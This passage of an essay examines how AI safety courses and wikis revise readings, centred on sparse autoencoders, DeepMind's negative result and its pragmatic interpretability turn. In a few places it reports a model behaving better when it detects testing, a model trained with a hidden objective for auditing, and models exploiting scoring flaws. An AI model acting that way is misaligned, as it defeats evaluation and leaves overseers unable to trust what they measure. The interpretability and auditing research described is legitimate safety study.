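One commenter on the post thought the task was wrong for the method. An autoencoder learns from the model's activity without labels, so it may find the model's own concept of "harmful intent", which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe is trained on the benchmark's labels, so it should do better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because the model's own concepts matter more there. This seems a fairer test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works, but not of whether they detect harm well.

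Marks had a different use in mind. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender, and no available data separates the two. A person could read the classifier's features and switch off the ones about gender, which Marks and his colleagues had done with some success. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than they thought, but he still believed few other methods could help when the right data doesn't exist.

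This differs from the DeepMind test, in which Smith and colleagues restricted a classifier to a few features and let training choose them, so nobody used the features' meanings to make the choice. Their result is strong evidence against that use of autoencoders, but it provides little evidence about cases where a person reads the features and decides which ones to trust.

### Pragmatic interpretability

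In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's wider change of direction. It recommended choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then finding a "proxy task" on today's models to measure progress towards it. It also recommended trying simple methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

Sparse autoencoders were its example of what goes wrong otherwise. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to get more accurate reconstructions from fewer active features. It made progress by that measure but couldn't say what the progress meant, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable. The team learned far more from trying to use the features.

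Its main success story came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better. (The direction might also have contained something that made the model misbehave, though DeepMind's team doubted it.)

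The team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It still considered them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but thought that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset and use a simpler tool.

Critics worry that this standard rewards the wrong work. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so the research that survives a comparison with them will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it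 to do. They still thought too many people in the field were doing it.

Both sides can accept the negative result on harmful-intent detection. They disagree about whether sparse autoencoders' failure at such tasks is a good reason to stop trying to understand models in detail, and the harmful-intent test can't settle that question.

### Successes since the negative result

The clearest success came in the same month. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with sparse autoencoders succeeded, but they also had the model's training data, which included suspicious documents about the objective. Marks, who led the work, reported that an ordinary search of the data by meaning was a good alternative to the autoencoders. It isn't clear how well autoencoders would work without such documents.

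Anthropic also developed *cross-layer transcoders*, which use a similar dictionary to approximate a model's calculations across its layers, instead of only describing one activation. Researchers used them to discover that a model planned ahead, for instance by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. The researchers had no labelled examples of planning, so a linear probe was not an obvious alternative.

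The natural language autoencoder, a looser relative of the sparse autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary words. MIT's student group MAIA teaches it in 2026 as a way to find thoughts that a model doesn't express, such as the thought that it is being tested. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the description may be invented, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to it.

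Even DeepMind's team kept releasing autoencoders. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after its post on pragmatic interpretability, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the public collection it had used in the harmful-intent test. A reading list that dropped the method after March 2025 would therefore have overcorrected.

### Reading lists before and after March 2025

BlueDot's course taught the method enthusiastically in 2024. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes an activity in which participants browsed an autoencoder's features. Most found it engaging, but the browsing tool confused some until the organisers gave better instructions.

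BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, from a later edition of the same course, lists a popular explanation of "Towards Monosemanticity" as core reading and Anthropic's two papers as optional. According to one participant's account, *Welcome to my AI safety project*, a run of that course lasted from October 2024 to February 2025, so it ended just before DeepMind published its result.

*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a page for a reading group's meeting on 28 March, is the only list in the sample that includes the DeepMind post itself. Its organisers put the post under further reading, labelled "GDM Depriortizing SAE Research". They gave no year for the meeting. If it was in 2025, they responded to the post within the month, faster than any other organiser in the six cases, but if it was in 2026, they took a year.

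*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* lists "Towards Monosemanticity" as a core reading but includes no negative result. The week on red teaming links to a Reddit announcement from late April 2025, so the organisers were still editing the list after DeepMind's post. But the interpretability week came three weeks before the red teaming week, so they may have taught it before they could react to the post.

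| List | Autoencoder readings | DeepMind's negative result |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, *Unit 6* | Popular explanation core, Anthropic's papers optional | Not yet published during the dated run |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability*, 28 March | Popular explanation and "Scaling Monosemanticity" core | Further reading |
| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | "Towards Monosemanticity" core | Absent |
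| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | Hidden-objective study core, popular explanation and "Scaling Monosemanticity" optional | Second-hand, in a core reading |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Hidden-objective study recommended, Anthropic's two papers in the lowest tier | Absent |

In 2026, BlueDot Impact has two pages of readings on interpretability. The core readings on the page about putting interpretability into practice cover linear probes and the hidden-objective study. The other page, in a copy from July 2026, lists "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" as a core reading. This is almost certainly the essay by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that the forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes. Hendrycks reports that DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, and that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

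That is a flagged mention, although participants get the result from a critic of the field rather than from the team that measured it. They also get a more sympathetic view from another core item, an interview in which Nanda explains why he no longer expects to reverse-engineer models completely. Rob Wiblin recorded the interview in July 2025, so this version of BlueDot's list appeared at least four months after DeepMind's post. The flag was there by July 2026, which makes the removal lag at most 16 months.

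Measuring from December 2025 is less useful. Neither BlueDot's 2026 lists nor MAIA's includes the post on pragmatic interpretability, but Nanda had already described much of the same change to Wiblin, so BlueDot's participants could learn about it without the post.

MAIA's participants are less likely to hear about the failed test. The week's overview ends with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI. That argument is about the whole field, so a participant could accept it without learning that autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe.

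Courses on the techniques themselves have changed less. *CAIAC Papers Week 4* (2025), from a student group that read "Towards Monosemanticity" in October 2025, introduced autoencoders as a promising answer to superposition. The university course *AI Interpretability* assigned the same paper for its week on autoencoders in April 2026. Teaching the paper is reasonable, since students need the original method to understand transcoders, but a sentence on the 2025 results would help them judge the method.

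### Whether the numbers helped

BlueDot took at most 16 months to report DeepMind's result, compared with a little over two years to partially flag the problems with amplification. Its main course took about two years to make the warning about debate a core reading, though that warning, like DeepMind's result, came from experiments. BlueDot is only one course provider, and several things other than DeepMind's numbers could explain the shorter lag for autoencoders.

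Before DeepMind's post, BlueDot's core readings already included a 2023 critique, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". That text is now optional and Hendrycks's essay is core, so the organisers may just have wanted a newer critique, and the one they chose happened to mention the result. They had also rebuilt the course, and may have replaced Anthropic's older papers with its newer ones without deciding that autoencoders had failed. Anthropic never withdrew from the method.

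The field's size and visibility probably mattered too. Many researchers were working on autoencoders and needed to know whether to continue, and LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to their curated selection. People who review the field reacted much faster than course organisers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) appeared about two weeks after DeepMind's December post and already lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

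The reading lists give some reason to think that DeepMind's prominence mattered more than its measurements. Kantamneni and colleagues also reported a negative result, on far more datasets and in a peer-reviewed paper, but none of the five lists in the table includes it. The reading group's label for DeepMind's post gave the laboratory's name and its decision, but not the test's findings. BlueDot and MAIA both feature Nanda's general views on interpretability prominently, but neither assigns his team's experiment. Even an optional listing might not reach many people, because Jones found that any given further resource was rarely read by more than 20 participants.

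## How reading lists and wikis are revised, and what old entries show

Adam Jones, then BlueDot's technical AI safety specialist, reviewed the March and June 2024 editions of its alignment course in detail. His reviews help explain how an old text can stay on a reading list even when nobody wants to defend it.

### How a reading stays or goes

BlueDot asks participants to rate each text out of five. In Jones's figures for March 2024, core texts averaged 4.35 across 6,118 ratings, and 91% of those texts averaged above 4. Scores this close together can identify a few unpopular texts but help little in choosing among the rest.

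For the June edition, Jones treated higher ratings as a sign of better texts, as long as the texts still taught what the organisers wanted participants to learn. He ultimately cared about whether graduates went on to do useful work, but that is hard to measure and can take years to show.

BlueDot didn't always remove texts with low ratings. The four least popular texts in March scored between 3.7 and 3.9, and BlueDot dropped one of them, an article about the chip maker Nvidia. Jones had already tried to replace the other three, which included an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, but couldn't find anything better that covered the same points. BlueDot's team wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight for the same reason.

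Most of the very low ratings were split about equally between people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard, which Jones took as a sign that the level was about right. But some participants complained that the reading took longer than BlueDot had estimated, and the organisers cut core texts from the heaviest sessions.

After the June course, BlueDot's organisers considered dropping AI control, which is research on preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Jones explained that later sessions didn't build on it, good texts were scarce, and people could easily learn about it afterwards. These were reasons for not teaching the topic, and none of them suggests that the research had failed. If BlueDot had dropped it, a researcher who saw only the two reading lists could have taken its removal as a judgement on the research.

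Jones never mentions an author's current view of their own work as a reason to keep or remove a text. The closest reasons appear in BlueDot Impact's summary of changes for June 2024. The organisers replaced some texts to reflect three months of progress in the field, and added a session partly because researchers were actively working on two topics the course had left out. An author's withdrawal could prompt a similar change, but only if an organiser heard about it and thought it mattered.

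Ratings can't show what an author now thinks of a work, because newcomers who rate it rarely know what the author has said since. Someone who gives Turner's power-seeking theorems five out of five may have found them clear and interesting without knowing that Turner regrets how people use them.

Course schedules also limit how quickly organisers can respond. BlueDot ran no edition of its alignment course between early 2023 and March 2024. Turner added the warning to his explainer in May 2023, so an organiser who read it that day would have waited about ten months to use it in a new edition. The feedback in March was so good that BlueDot Impact decided against drastic changes, on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

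That restraint ended in 2025, when BlueDot Impact announced that it would replace its courses with a new set, starting late that year. Its reasons were the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and more than 50 interviews with experts about how soon AI might pose major risks, how fast dangerous capabilities would spread and how much evidence governments would need before acting. When organisers rebuild a course like this, they can drop a dozen old texts without judging any of them wrong. The removal lag for each text would then depend mostly on when they rebuilt the course.

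### Who reads the optional texts

Jones found that optional texts rarely had more than 20 readers each, so an outdated optional text will mislead far fewer people than an outdated core one. Jones left out of this count any optional text that had once been core or that an exercise referred to, because including those would have made optional reading look more popular than it was.

This number may still understate the harm. As Jones pointed out, those 20 people could be the most engaged participants, and others may have read a text without marking it as read. Optional readings also received 2,282 of the participants' 8,400 ratings, more than a quarter. If the most engaged participants are also the most likely to become researchers, these readings could affect the field more than their small audience would suggest.

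Low readership also weakens any warning that organisers put only in the optional readings, as BlueDot did with the objection to debate in 2023.

### How one list becomes several

The Toronto group TAISI describes its autumn 2025 curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's, provided "for ease of access". Its fifth week covers robustness, unlearning and control, a session BlueDot added in June 2024, so TAISI must have copied that edition or a later one. The list may well have been up to date when TAISI copied it, but BlueDot was about to replace its courses, and the copy wouldn't update automatically.

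Suppose, with invented numbers, that five student groups have copied a list, and each has a one-in-three chance each year of checking its copy against the original. Two years after the original organisers remove an outdated text, about two of the five copies will still include it because those groups haven't checked, not because they weighed the evidence and decided to keep it.

Copying can also be much looser. In *AI Safety 101*, Jeanne Salle and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describe a course of ten two-hour sessions they taught to master's students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. They adapted some of the structure of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum without copying its list, then began turning their course into a textbook. The textbook's funding page on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, describes the original syllabus as "loosely inspired" by that curriculum.

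Their project became a free online textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), published through CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. According to CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* page, ML4Good, AI Safety Collab and other programmes have used it in their core curriculum, often for several cohorts. CeSIA's founders also created the ML4Good bootcamps, which organisers have repeated about a dozen times around the world. Ngo's choice about what beginners should learn could therefore influence someone at a bootcamp who has never seen his reading list.

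The textbook's writers had to explain each topic themselves, which gave them more chances to notice that problems had been found with an idea than pasting in a link would have. But a textbook can also keep readers from seeing a correction. Anyone who opens Turner's explainer sees his warning first, whereas someone who reads a summary of it in a textbook will see a warning only if the textbook includes one.

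Corrections can spread by the same route. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* page, BlueDot's interpretability curriculum includes writing by Segerie, presumably his 2023 critique of the field, which was once a core reading there. Segerie was an author of a course inspired by BlueDot's curriculum, and BlueDot later taught his doubts to its participants.

### Ways of correcting an old text

The *Preface* to a proposed AI safety textbook complains that the material on the Alignment Forum only grows, so newcomers face more of it every year unless someone condenses it. Forum users add new posts much more readily than they revise old ones. There are several ways to warn readers about an old text, but none covers every copy.

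The easiest revision is to label a whole page as archived, as Ngo did with his 2022 curriculum. Visitors then know not to treat the list as current, but they can't tell which of its texts have lost their authors' support, and most may still be fine. The label also doesn't help someone who copied the list before the label was added.

An author's note on the post itself is more informative. Turner's is a good example because he separates the mathematics he still accepts from the use he rejects. Ngo made a smaller correction in *What just happened?* (2026), his retrospective on the field. He had criticised Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how AI improves with scale. After receiving new evidence, he added a retraction in brackets but left the original wording, so readers can see both the mistaken claim and its retraction. Such notes help only if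 authors are willing to write them and readers go back to the original post.

LessWrong's annual review puts less of the burden on authors. Each December, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote. Authors can review their own posts. The delay gives people time to find out whether an idea was useful or just exciting when it was new.

However, the review normally considers a post only once, and authors often change their minds afterward. The first shard theory posts appeared in July 2022, so they came up for review in December 2023. Ten months later, Turner first explained why he had stopped working on the theory and what he wished he had done differently. DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders should come up for review in December 2026. A good result also brings a post more readers, and nobody withdraws the result if the author later has doubts.

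Wiki editors can revise an entry at any time, so they may be the fastest to update one. But speed doesn't guarantee a good edit. LessWrong's editors, for example, deleted a partly wrong warning about coherent extrapolated volition instead of correcting it. The quality of an edit depends on how well the editor has understood the source, and linking to the author's own statement helps others check.

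The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is the most systematic of these tools. Every year its reviewers sort the field's work into research agendas, about 70 in the 2025 edition. According to the *Methodology*, they moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom and put those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard" section. In most cases they first asked the researchers involved whether they had missed anything. They also asked 10 friends in the field to read the draft, and then 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best.

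This makes the review useful for checking whether anyone still works on an idea, but not whether the idea is right. A sound agenda can end up in the Graveyard because its only researcher changed jobs, and a seriously flawed one can stay out as long as people keep publishing on it. The reviewers searched for critiques, but found technical ones somewhat rare and thought they had probably missed many. They also warn readers not to infer much from the absence of a paper or researcher.

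The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, partly because the reviewers searched more thoroughly. They estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year and expect that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense. A course organiser who wants to stay up to date could still benefit from spending an afternoon with it before each new edition of the course.

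### The case for slow updating

Old entries can be read unfavourably, as a sign that people in the field are slow to learn from their mistakes. In the first of his 2026 retrospectives, Richard Ngo wrote that the community was "doing very badly at learning from the past decade" (quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*). His criticism is especially interesting because he also designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*).

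Ngo's main complaint is about the strategy of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He argues that they helped make AI more powerful while believing, or telling themselves, that they were making it safer. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano and others justified it as a first step towards supervising AI that people couldn't otherwise check. Ngo thinks it helped produce ChatGPT, but that the next step more or less never came.

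Another of Ngo's examples is closer to the kind of persistence measured in the six cases, because he thinks an argument has outlasted its main premise. Some researchers worried about an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources, such as spare computing hardware, that would let AI improve very suddenly once somebody used it. They argued that faster progress now would use up the stock and make later progress slower and safer. That argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits later progress. Ngo points out that many people in AI safety now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If they are right, a shortage of chips won't slow it down much. Ngo doesn't expect this kind of rapid improvement himself, but he thinks people who do can no longer use the old justification.

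The example shows people failing to connect two of their beliefs. The same thing seems to happen when a course teaches a framework and its refutation in separate weeks. But Ngo's evidence comes from what researchers did and how they explained it. He doesn't examine whether courses kept old readings, so citing him as having shown that those readings reflect the same failure would overstate his findings.

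Ngo points out that few of the field's most influential people have written a public account of what they got right and wrong, which is a problem for anyone measuring persistence. He gives Christiano some credit for writing one about human feedback, though he finds it defensive, and names Yudkowsky among those who haven't. He proposes that people state which beliefs a decision depends on, then say publicly when events disprove one of those beliefs or when they change their reasons.

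Removal lags are measured from this kind of statement, so the six cases over-represent candid authors. Turner has said publicly what he regrets, and that lets a researcher find courses and papers that ignored him. An author who quietly lost interest in an idea would never enter the sample, and people might have gone on teaching that idea for longer.

A commenter on Ngo's retrospective suggested why candour is rare. In early 2023, the commenter's research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, decided not to publish them, and got almost no credit for holding back. The commenter thought that pursuing them might have made the group larger and its members richer and better known. Instead, the group struggled to keep people and get funding. In the commenter's view, such incentives gradually change what people believe, and intelligent people are no better protected because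 they can invent better justifications. Withdrawing an idea is often similarly unrewarding, since the author gives up some credit for the original work and may get little for the correction.

### The case for keeping old texts

An old text can also be useful to people who know what is wrong with it. Jones found that discussions went better when facilitators asked participants how they would improve a proposal than when they asked only why it might fail. A proposal with a known flaw suits this exercise because it gives participants something to fix. They eventually need to learn what the flaw was, or they may leave with a repaired version of an idea that has a deeper problem.

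Other texts are old without being outdated. One participant's notes, *AGI Fundamentals* (2023), list MIRI's "Four Background Claims", from 2015, among the first week's readings. The participant read it as an explanation of MIRI's mission. A text can still explain a mission eight years later, and MIRI didn't put policy ahead of its research until 2024. A reading's age is therefore weaker evidence that it is outdated than a dated withdrawal would be.

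The originator of a framework can also be wrong to give up on it. Agent foundations complicates any attempt to use Ngo's complaint against old reading lists, because Ngo now hopes that this research can help align AI systems built from ordinary neural networks. If he is right, MIRI's leaders gave up on it too early, and BlueDot dropped a unit that its participants should have studied. Anyone who treats every removal of old material as a sign of learning would then wrongly count BlueDot's decision as a success.

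*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, gives a different reason for slow change. Its author argues that people rarely give up one way of seeing a subject for another until experiments can distinguish the two. For years, arguments about AI systems with unexpected goals could hardly be tested. The author thinks recent language models now provide evidence that favours the older alignment ideas, for instance by exploiting flaws in how developers score their work.

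This seems too generous to the older ideas in general. A model that cheats on a test supports the claim that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but it is very little evidence about whether amplification works or how to extrapolate humanity's wishes. The point about timing is better. Where nobody has run a decisive test, an organiser who keeps teaching an idea after its author loses hope may just be unsure who is right, which is reasonable.

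### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest step would be to ask the organisers why they kept an old entry. If most of them had never heard about the withdrawal, the entry would show that news of withdrawals spreads slowly. If they knew and could explain their choice, keeping the text would be closer to considered disagreement. BlueDot's reviews suggest that many would give a more ordinary reason, such as that participants liked the text or that there was nothing better on the topic.

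People may invent good reasons afterwards, so an experiment would be more convincing. A researcher could pick frameworks that their originators had clearly scaled back, find courses that still taught them without a flag, and send a short, neutral note about this to a random half of the organisers. If those organisers flagged or dropped the framework much more often in their next edition than the others did, they had probably kept it because they didn't know it had been scaled back. If the note made no difference, the organisers either had their reasons or didn't think an author's opinion mattered.

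This would need more courses than the ten documents in the sample. If 20% of organisers would change their lists anyway and 60% would after getting the note, the researcher would need about 25 independent lists in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. Copies of the same list would have to go in the same half, since a change to one might spread to the others.

Existing lists can provide weaker evidence. When an organiser has replaced most of the readings around an old text, they probably looked at that text too and decided to keep it. The spring 2025 curriculum fits this description. Its organisers can reasonably cite later research on debate to defend keeping the proposal as a core reading, but that research doesn't justify leaving the main objection optional.

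What participants believe when they finish also matters. In June 2024, BlueDot added comprehension exercises to every session of the learning phase, and participants marked their own answers. Jones reports that the exercises were popular. They could easily include a question about the strongest objection to a proposal, or about what its author thinks now. If most participants could answer it, the old text would do little harm, wherever it appeared on the list.
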